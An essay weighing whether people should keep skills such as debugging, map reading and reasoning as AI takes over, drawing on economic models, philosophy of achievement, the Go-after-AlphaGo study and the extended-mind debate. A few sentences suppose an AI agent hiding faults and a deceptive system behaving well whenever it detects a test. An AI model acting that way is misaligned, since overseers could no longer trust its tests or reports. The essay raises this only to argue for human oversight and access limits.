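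AI can also produce general knowledge itself. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are available to every biologist. Acemoglu and colleagues find that their main results still hold in this case unless AI-generated data can fully replace human effort. In their version with AI-generated data, a collapse leaves some general knowledge instead of none.

A more serious problem is the assumption that specific advice is worthless without general knowledge. This is true for a doctor who has to interpret a recommendation, but not when an agent repairs the shopkeeper's refund code itself, because the shopkeeper benefits without understanding servers. Human ignorance would matter later if the agent encountered a new kind of fault that neither it nor anyone else could explain.

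Kallel and El Louadi say the most distinctive prediction of Acemoglu and colleagues' model is wrong if AI's recommendations don't get worse in fields where people have stopped sharing knowledge. But in the basic version of that model, the AI's accuracy is fixed. Its advice stays good but becomes useless because people can't apply it, so a fair test would have to measure the quality of people's decisions.

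Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model leaves out overlapping generations and differences in people's preferences, and argues that including them would change its results about stability. Some people enjoy learning and would keep doing it no matter what the AI could do, and older people could pass on what they know. Alarm about new ways of thinking has also often proved wrong. Kallel and El Louadi recall Socrates' warning, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, that writing would make people forgetful, but they concede that AI differs from writing because it can replace reasoning.

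The model implies that society would be best off with AI of limited accuracy. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the research, describes a temporary moratorium on AI agents to rebuild knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi doubt that this is feasible, since no company wants to make its product worse and a cap would need international agreement. They prefer the model's other remedy, helping people pool what they learn. In the model, this always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely.

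How people pool knowledge also matters. In a companion paper, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that learning gets worse in at least one respect when one global system for combining knowledge replaces several specialised ones.

Even if the whole model is right, it gives little support for unaided practice. When the programmer spends a Friday finding the cause of a fault the agent has already explained, she keeps her skill but adds nothing to what others know. She would add to it by investigating a fault nobody has explained and publishing the answer, even if an AI helped her.

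### The case against keeping skills

A company worried about AI mistakes could have other AI systems check the work. They can read every change, don't get tired, and cost much less than people. Suppose one in 500 of an agent's changes has a fault and an AI reviewer misses a tenth of the faults. One in every 5,000 changes would then be faulty and get through. A second reviewer with the same miss rate would cut that to one in 50,000, which few human reviewers could match.

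The best reply is that the second reviewer helps this much only if it misses different faults. If both reviewers are copies of the same model, the figure may stay at one in 5,000. Someone also has to check that the reviewers work, and a third AI used for this would need checking too. But this doesn't show that the second reviewer has to be human. Another company's model may differ more from the agent than a programmer who learned to program by reading the agent's code. A company also doesn't need an expert for every service, because it can test its AI reviewers with a few people who can plant faults and recognise real ones.

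Research on *alignment*, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, could also make failures rarer. If it reduced p from 3% to 0.3%, practice would no longer be worth its cost to the payments company. But companies tend to give more responsibility to systems they trust. If ΔL rose from $60 million to $600 million while p fell, practice would be as worthwhile as before. Alignment also doesn't prevent power cuts or attacks by outsiders, so even a perfectly aligned agent could have been offline when the programmer needed it.

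This reply holds only if the stakes rise. A spare system may also handle an outage more cheaply than a trained team. If people one day have as much reason to trust AI agents as they have to trust compilers, they could let many more skills lapse.

Another objection is that human intervention often makes results worse. *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* (In-Mind) reports that people with AI help are often less accurate than the AI alone at diagnosing patients, screening baggage and matching faces. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) reports the same tendency in judgement tasks generally, though human-AI teams tend to do well at creating content and formulating problems. In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because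 they overrated their own information. They also made less effort when the AI was confident.

The break-even rule should include the cost of bad interventions. If the payments company's team takes over from a system that is working properly twice a year, at $300,000 each time, the yearly cost rises to $1.4 million and p has to exceed 2.3%.

These studies, however, concern people who second-guess an AI that is working. Someone who takes over when the AI is offline has no AI decisions to make worse. This is a good reason to keep people able to take over, even where they should stop overruling routine decisions. That ability helps less when a system fails but keeps running, as when an agent continues to approve payments using old data. Someone then has to judge whether the AI is wrong, and people in these studies make that judgement badly.

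The most radical objection is that skill will be useless against systems far beyond human ability. If an agent designed a payment network too complex for anyone to understand in a lifetime, ten years of debugging experience would not help the programmer find its faults, especially if the agent were hiding them.

However, people can sometimes judge what they couldn't produce, as the shopkeeper could with a blocked card. Many of the systems companies use may also remain understandable to people for years after the most advanced ones no longer are. But a deceptive system might behave well whenever it detected a test.

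People would have to rely on protections they had set up against such a system beforehand, such as limits on what it can access. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that people could keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI. Designing such protections takes skill, but that skill is useful only while people can still impose them.

If AI makes human skill either unnecessary or futile, the payments company will waste the $800,000 a year it spends on practice. But it can't be sure that either will happen. Even if it sees only a one-in-three chance that skill will still make a difference, the practice is worth paying for as long as p would be above 4% if skill does make a difference.

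### Which skills the arguments support

The argument for stepping in is a reason to keep people who can diagnose and repair systems whose failure would do great harm before other help arrived. The argument for independent judgement is a reason to keep people who can decide a case unaided, but only in fields where they are accurate enough to improve on the AI. Concern about influence is a reason to preserve the ability to tell how well AI serves people, and to keep enough working knowledge in public institutions for them to manage without a supplier. Shared knowledge depends on people who investigate new problems and publish what they find.

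None of this gives the programmer a reason to remember the syntax of a sorting routine or to write ordinary functions by hand, unless she needs these skills for a repair. It also gives most people no reason to practise more arithmetic than they need to notice an absurd result.

A skill can be worth keeping for one person but not for another. Suppose a driver's satellite navigation fails once every five years, and reading a map would then save her an hour. On average the skill saves her 12 minutes a year, which is less time than she would spend practising it. A mountain rescuer who uses the same satellites has good reason to practise, because an injured person could die if his navigation fails and he can't read a map.

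## Whether thinking for oneself is worth keeping for its own sake

A driver who would save only 12 minutes a year by reading maps might still want to know her way around her city. If she wants this for its own sake, she treats the knowledge as having final value. Real cases nearly always mix final value with usefulness, so it helps to imagine a case where usefulness makes no difference.

Suppose two islands, Alder and Birch, are equally safe, rich and happy, and will stay that way. People in Alder understand their world and reason well enough to explain why their bridges stand and find the weak step in a politician's argument. In Birch, AI does this for people and never fails or misleads them. When a woman there wonders why a bridge stands, the AI starts to explain, but she loses interest halfway and goes swimming. She still has the modest abilities that make her choices her own. Does Birch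 lack anything worth having?

Many people would prefer Alder, but possibly for reasons the example is meant to exclude. An AI that never fails is hard to imagine, and someone who pictures it breaking down is worrying about safety again. People also tend to favour what they are used to. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the *reversal test* in 2006 to check for this bias. Someone who thinks it would be bad in itself if everyone reasoned a little less well should ask whether it would be good in itself if everyone reasoned a little better. If she thinks both changes would be bad, she has to explain why the current level is the right one.

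### Understanding and achievement

The philosopher Thomas Hurka defends a view that implies Birch lacks something, even if nobody there misses it. In *Perfectionism* (1993), he argues that a good life develops the capacities central to human nature, which include forming well-grounded beliefs and carrying out plans. In his theory, knowing a principle that explains every bridge is worth more than knowing how many rivets one bridge has, and carrying out a plan with many connected parts is worth more than a single simple act. The theory gives the programmer a reason to understand how payments work, but hardly any reason to memorise error codes.

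Critics ask why belonging to human nature should make a capacity good, since people may also be cruel by nature. Hurka replies with an account of which properties are essential to humans, but a defender of Alder can instead drop the appeal to nature and claim directly that understanding is good. Bostrom and Anders Sandberg make this kind of claim when they call most cognitive functions "intrinsically desirable", in a passage quoted in IAI's *The hidden risks of Neuralink*. The direct claim is simpler, but it gives little reason to accept it to someone who doesn't already find it plausible.

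Achievement may be a separate good. Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently produces some result, and explains its value partly by the effort of will it takes. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, adapt this account to work. They judge an achievement by four things:

- how valuable the result is
- how much the person contributed to it, other than by luck
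- what it cost her in effort, time or training
- how voluntary her actions were

Automation can reduce a worker's contribution, the effort she makes, and the value of her task. A programmer who once repaired a shop's payment service now approves an AI agent's repair. The shop gets the same result, but she contributes less to it and with less effort. If her job shrinks to keeping the agent running, her task also becomes less valuable. Danaher and Nyholm compare such workers to a musician's road crew, who make the concert possible but don't perform in it. They call this loss an *achievement gap*.

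People who direct machines keep more of the achievement, because they still decide what to make. But the engineers who built AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, can't take credit for its individual moves, which surprised them. Danaher and Nyholm accept that people could make up for lost achievements by doing something more valuable, but doubt that most workers will get the chance. That forecast about jobs could be wrong, since the programmer, working alone with an agent, might build a shop that used to need ten people. In Birch, people can't make up for lost achievements this way, because the AI does the more valuable things too.

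Effort also matters less to Danaher and Nyholm than to Bradford. An opera might be no less of an achievement because Mozart composed it more easily than a lesser composer could. They also hold that making a task arbitrarily harder earns no extra praise, and that finding an easier way can be an achievement in itself. If they are right, the woman in Birch is worse off because she does so little of what makes her life good, rather than simply because her life is easy.

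### Difficulty that people choose

People in Birch could take up chess. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defines playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she accepts a rule that makes her use clubs because without it there would be no golf. Suits then imagines a Utopia in which machines meet every need, and argues that only games would be left to do. One inhabitant builds houses and another does science, but since computers could supply any house or answer at once, both are really playing games.

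Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what would give people purpose if technology could do everything better than they could. One of his suggestions is that they could adopt artificial purposes, including goals that count only if they reach them by their own efforts. Other people can also create needs that no machine can meet. If a bride wants her father to write his own wedding speech, an AI can't write it for him, even if its speech would be better.

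Whether a difficulty is arbitrary depends on the goal, so Danaher and Nyholm's point about arbitrary difficulty doesn't necessarily count against games, even though every game makes something harder than it has to be. If the programmer only wants customers to get their refunds, switching off the agent just delays them. But the agent's answer would spoil her attempt if she wants to find the fault herself, just as carrying the ball would spoil a round of golf.

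Games can therefore preserve a person's contribution, effort and freedom of choice, but they usually produce a less valuable result. Someone who works for years to find the cause of a disease has done something difficult that also saves lives. If she rediscovers a cause that the AI found decades ago, her work is still difficult but saves no one. Suits's Grasshopper foresees that this will trouble people. He imagines the Utopians deciding that a life of mere games is hardly worth living, and then deceiving themselves into believing that houses built by people are better and that solved problems need solving again.

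Their self-deception suggests that people want their efforts to be needed, and no game can fully satisfy that desire. But games may still have value, since plenty of people already organise their lives around climbing or music, knowing that nobody depends on it. Games would bring Birch closer to Alder. How much Birch would still lack depends on how much of an achievement's value comes from its result.

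### Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have faced a version of this problem since March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one. Since then, nobody has needed a person to find the best move. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines what happened to human play. It compares 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021 with the best moves available, as judged by KataGo, another program stronger than any person.

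The quality of the moves had stayed fairly flat for 66 years, but it began to rise after 2016–2017, when AlphaGo won and other strong programs appeared. To measure originality, the researchers found the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before, and subtracted its number from 60. A game that left known play at move 10 scores 50, and one that left it earlier scores higher. Scores had tended to fall as players used up the possible openings, but they rose sharply after AlphaGo. New moves also became better. Before strong AI, they were about 0.6 points worse than familiar moves on the researchers' index of quality, and afterwards they were only about 0.1 points worse.

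Some of this improvement could have come from memorising the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues tested that explanation. About 60% of moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from the best line, which a memorised sequence wouldn't cover. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that was new in the records, yet play between moves 21 and 50 also got better. The players had apparently learned something they could use in unfamiliar positions. The study can't rule out other causes of the improvement, but its sharp onset after decades of little change makes AI a likely cause.

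The study covers only the first 60 moves of each game. One comment on *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*, an online essay about players who rely on these programs, claims that play hasn't improved after move 60, when the decisive fighting happens and players can no longer rely on memorised patterns. Another suggests that people may simply have had the most to learn from AI in the early moves. A third points out that recognising a good move is much easier than finding one, just as checking a mathematical proof is easier than constructing it. These are opinions from a comment thread, but they identify a real limit of the study.

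Go also differs from Birch because professionals have to choose their own moves in tournaments, which gave them a strong reason to learn from the programs and not just copy them. The rules preserved a small Alder in a world where the AI was better. Without such rules, people may just copy the AI. According to the same discussion, some teachers at Chinese Go schools let students consult AI during online practice games.

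Even among professionals, the effect of AI depended on what they wanted from the game. Shin and colleagues quote Lee's early reaction: "AlphaGo made me realize that I must study Go more." He retired in November 2019, and Danaher and Nyholm report that he saw no point in continuing because even the best human player was no longer at the top. He could still play well and originally, but AI had made being the best impossible, and that was apparently a large part of why he played.

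### Why the loss may not matter

If only experience matters, Birch lacks nothing, because people there feel just as good as people in Alder. Robert Nozick challenged this view in 1974 by imagining a machine that gives people any experience they like, such as writing a great novel, while they float in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in. But the woman in Birch has real friends and true beliefs, so someone can reject the machine because it deceives people or cuts them off from others and still see nothing wrong with Birch.

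If only preferences matter, the conclusion is the same as long as people in Birch get everything they want. There would be a loss if some of them longed to understand bridges and couldn't. But the AI could teach them, and anyone who then stopped after ten minutes presumably wanted to swim more than to learn.

More of a capacity doesn't always make a life better either. *When is diminishment a form of enhancement?* considers interventions that weaken capacities such as concentration or recollection. A man who remembers an assault in perfect detail might be better off with a worse memory. His case doesn't show that memory has no final value, since the suffering could outweigh it.

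Keeping a skill also takes time. Someone who practises for four hours a week over a 40-year career spends about 8,300 hours on it, or nearly a year and a half of waking life. She could have spent that time with her children or learned the cello. A perfectionist, who values developing human capacities for its own sake, would not count choosing the cello as a loss, because learning it also takes memory, attention and planning. The time required is therefore a good argument against keeping a particular old skill for its own sake, but a much weaker one against keeping up demanding mental activity in general.

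People in Alder may also be less independent than they sound. In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors. The experiment took too much work and too many kinds of expertise for any one author to do it all or fully check it, so each had to trust the others. Hardwig concludes that people can sometimes be rational only by declining to think for themselves, because an amateur who insists on judging the physics will judge it badly. An engineer in Alder who can explain a bridge still takes her doctor's word about her heart. She and the woman in Birch both depend on others for nearly everything they know.

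In Alder, unlike in Birch, everything people rely on is understood by someone. Whether this matters for its own sake depends on whose understanding has value. If only each person's own understanding does, the average resident of Alder is better off than her counterpart in Birch, but perhaps not by much. If it is also good that humanity understands its world, Birch has lost something large, and a few hundred curious people could restore much of it.

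### What writing did to memory

People have worried about losses like these since at least Plato's *Phaedrus*. In it, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who offers King Thamus the art of writing as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus objects that people will stop exercising their memories because they can rely on writing, and that they will seem wise without being so.

A World Economic Forum article (2021) replies that many people can still memorise things when they have to, so technology has reduced the need to memorise, not the ability. This is plausible for the general capacity but less so for the skill, since few people today could recite a long epic poem. Nobody tested Greek memories before writing spread, so we don't know how much people lost. Even if Thamus was right, few of us regret the loss, because writing gave us science that builds on earlier work, laws that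 people can look up, and novels. By analogy, people who grow up with AI won't regret the reasoning they never learned to do.

They may well not, but their contentment would be weak evidence that they had lost nothing. Someone who has never had a trained memory can't know what it would be like to have memorised the *Iliad*, and the woman in Birch can't miss an understanding she has never had. John Stuart Mill suggested in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that to compare two pleasures we should ask people who have experienced both. Nobody alive has lived in both an oral and a literate civilisation. Many adults have worked both with and without AI, but there will be far fewer of them in 30 years.

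The programmer and the people of Alder aren't neutral judges either. The programmer spent ten years learning to debug and may overrate the skill for that reason. People in Alder prize reasoning partly because they were brought up to. If we ignored every judgement shaped by upbringing, we would have to ignore theirs too, along with our own approval of literacy. The absence of regret is therefore weak evidence, and we have to ask directly what people gained and gave up. The gains from writing are large and easy to name. In the comparison between the islands, the gains cancel out because both are equally well off, so we can't use the success of writing to choose between them.

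Thamus's second complaint about writing was that it would make people seem wise without being wise. This fits AI better than it fits books, because readers, unlike AI users, still have to do their own reasoning. For example, people who used ChatGPT on logic problems overestimated their scores.

### When a tool extends a person and when it replaces her

Perhaps people in Birch do reason well, because the AI is part of their minds. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in "The Extended Mind" (1998) that thinking can include things outside the head. Their character Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, just as another person would remember it. In *Rethinking Alsberg*, De Stefano explains that under their parity principle, a process outside the head counts as thinking if we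 would call it thinking had it happened inside the head.

Clark applied this idea to generative AI in 2025. According to *Cognitive Debt*, he argued that humans have always been "hybrid thinking systems" and used the Go players as an example of people thinking better with AI. New Scientist reports that he considers extending the mind this way neither good nor bad in itself. In an interview that Downes (2025) quotes, Clark says that outside information counts as part of a person's mind if it is "properly integrated" with what her brain knows.

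Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he always has it with him, finds things in it easily and trusts it without hesitation. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it down, although they weren't sure that this fourth condition was necessary. The woman in Birch meets the first three with her AI. If those are enough, the AI is part of her mind, partly because she never questions it, but that lack of questioning is also what makes cognitive surrender look bad. If the fourth is needed as well, the AI isn't part of her mind, because it gives her conclusions she has never considered. Clark himself advises people to evaluate critically what they take into their minds, which *Cognitive Debt* reports under the name "extended cognitive hygiene". Someone who follows this advice trusts her AI less automatically than Otto trusts his notebook.

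A different objection, from De Stefano, is that if a person and her tool form a single thinking system, it becomes hard to say that she has handed over or lost anything. He prefers the view of Paul Alsberg, a German physician and philosopher who argued in 1922 that tools replace parts of the body instead of extending them, as a hammer replaces the fist in driving a nail. De Stefano reports that Clark himself considers it an open question how to tell impoverished thinking from mere laziness in such a hybrid system.

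We can describe the loss without deciding where the mind ends. Fasoli, Cassinadri and Ienca (2025), whom De Stefano quotes, use the term *technologically induced cognitive diminishment* for cases where a technology lowers the "cognitive abilities or cognitive performances" of healthy people. They distinguish short-term from long-term effects, and worse performance from weakened ability. By this definition, the programmer's ability to write repairs may have diminished over years even while she and the agent together work faster than ever.

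De Stefano also uses Fasoli's division of mental tools into substitutes, complements and transformative tools. An AI is a substitute for a translator if she sends off its version of a poem, and a complement if she only asks it about rare meanings of words. If years of such questions teach her to notice patterns of sound she used to miss, the AI has transformed how she reads.

A practical test is whether the translator could catch a subtly wrong answer from the AI. If she would probably notice it, or could find the mistake once a reader complained, she is still using her own understanding and the tool extends it. If the translation would go out wrong and she couldn't say why, the tool has replaced her in that task, however closely the two are connected. *AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) argues for treating AI as part of its user, but even it leaves goals and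 value judgements to the human. It describes the danger as delegation without clear boundaries, not deskilling as such.

Any view that values unaided thinking has to be careful about disability. Cassinadri and Fasoli (2023), in *Rejecting the extended cognition moral narrative*, discuss Dana, a student with a learning disability who uses a graphic organiser to plan and make decisions. The philosopher Caroline King argues that it would be unfair to say Dana can't do these things just because she needs a tool. King thinks that if the organiser is only a tool, we have to credit Dana with less thinking than her classmates, which marginalises her. She therefore sees an ethical reason to count the organiser as part of Dana's mind.

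Cassinadri and Fasoli reject this reasoning. Being kinder doesn't make a description true, and the argument assumes that people who think less without help deserve less regard. Counting only how much thinking each student does also overlooks the skill Dana needs to choose and manage her tools. The same reply defends the view that thinking for oneself is valuable for its own sake, since someone can believe that sight is valuable without believing that blind people matter less.

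On a perfectionist view, what matters for Dana is how much she can understand and do, and the organiser increases both. Baylor University's *Digital Dementia* describes a similar benefit for older people, who can use reminders, navigation and online banking to stay independent as their general cognitive abilities decline. If an AI lets a man with severe dyslexia argue his case in writing for the first time, he is exercising his reason more than before. The case for Alder gives him no reason to stop using the AI, and any rule that made everyone write unaided would limit his exercise of reason, which the rule was meant to protect.

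If a tool is part of someone's mind, it also matters who controls it. Stronge (2026) raises this question about large technology companies in *The ethics of extension*. Otto owns his notebook, but a company can change the programmer's AI assistant overnight.

### Disagreements about facts, values and definitions

We can tell what kind of disagreement two people are having by asking whether they would still disagree if they agreed on every fact. One factual question is whether years of AI use weaken reasoning in general. *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) finds that digital tools may improve short-term performance while weakening unaided ability, but notes that long-term studies are lacking, especially of adults and professionals. Another factual question is whether Go players understand the moves they learned from AI, which researchers could test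 by giving the players unfamiliar positions from late in the game.

The thought experiment assumes that Birch is as happy as Alder, but whether this would be true in real life is another factual question. If people need some struggle to stay content, someone who cares only about happiness would have a good reason to prefer Alder. She and Hurka would then recommend similar lives for different reasons.

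They would still disagree about the imagined Birch, where everyone is happy by assumption. No study of brains or skills could settle whether it is better to understand a bridge than just to benefit from it, how much of an achievement's value comes from its result, or whether it matters that some human understands what people rely on.

The dispute about the extended mind fits neither description well. Cassinadri and Fasoli report an argument that no experiment can currently show whether a closely connected tool is part of someone's thinking or only a cause of it, because both views predict the same behaviour. The answer depends on what we decide to count as thinking, but it wouldn't settle the question of value. Someone could agree that the AI is part of the Birch woman's mind and still think her life would be better if more of the understanding took place in her brain.

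People who agree that understanding has final value can also disagree about how much. Suppose Birch offered its residents one more year of healthy life than Alder. Some people who preferred Alder when everything else was equal would now move to Birch, while others would move only for five or ten more years. A person can choose to give up those years herself, but if she makes that choice for other people, she has to answer the charge of paternalism.
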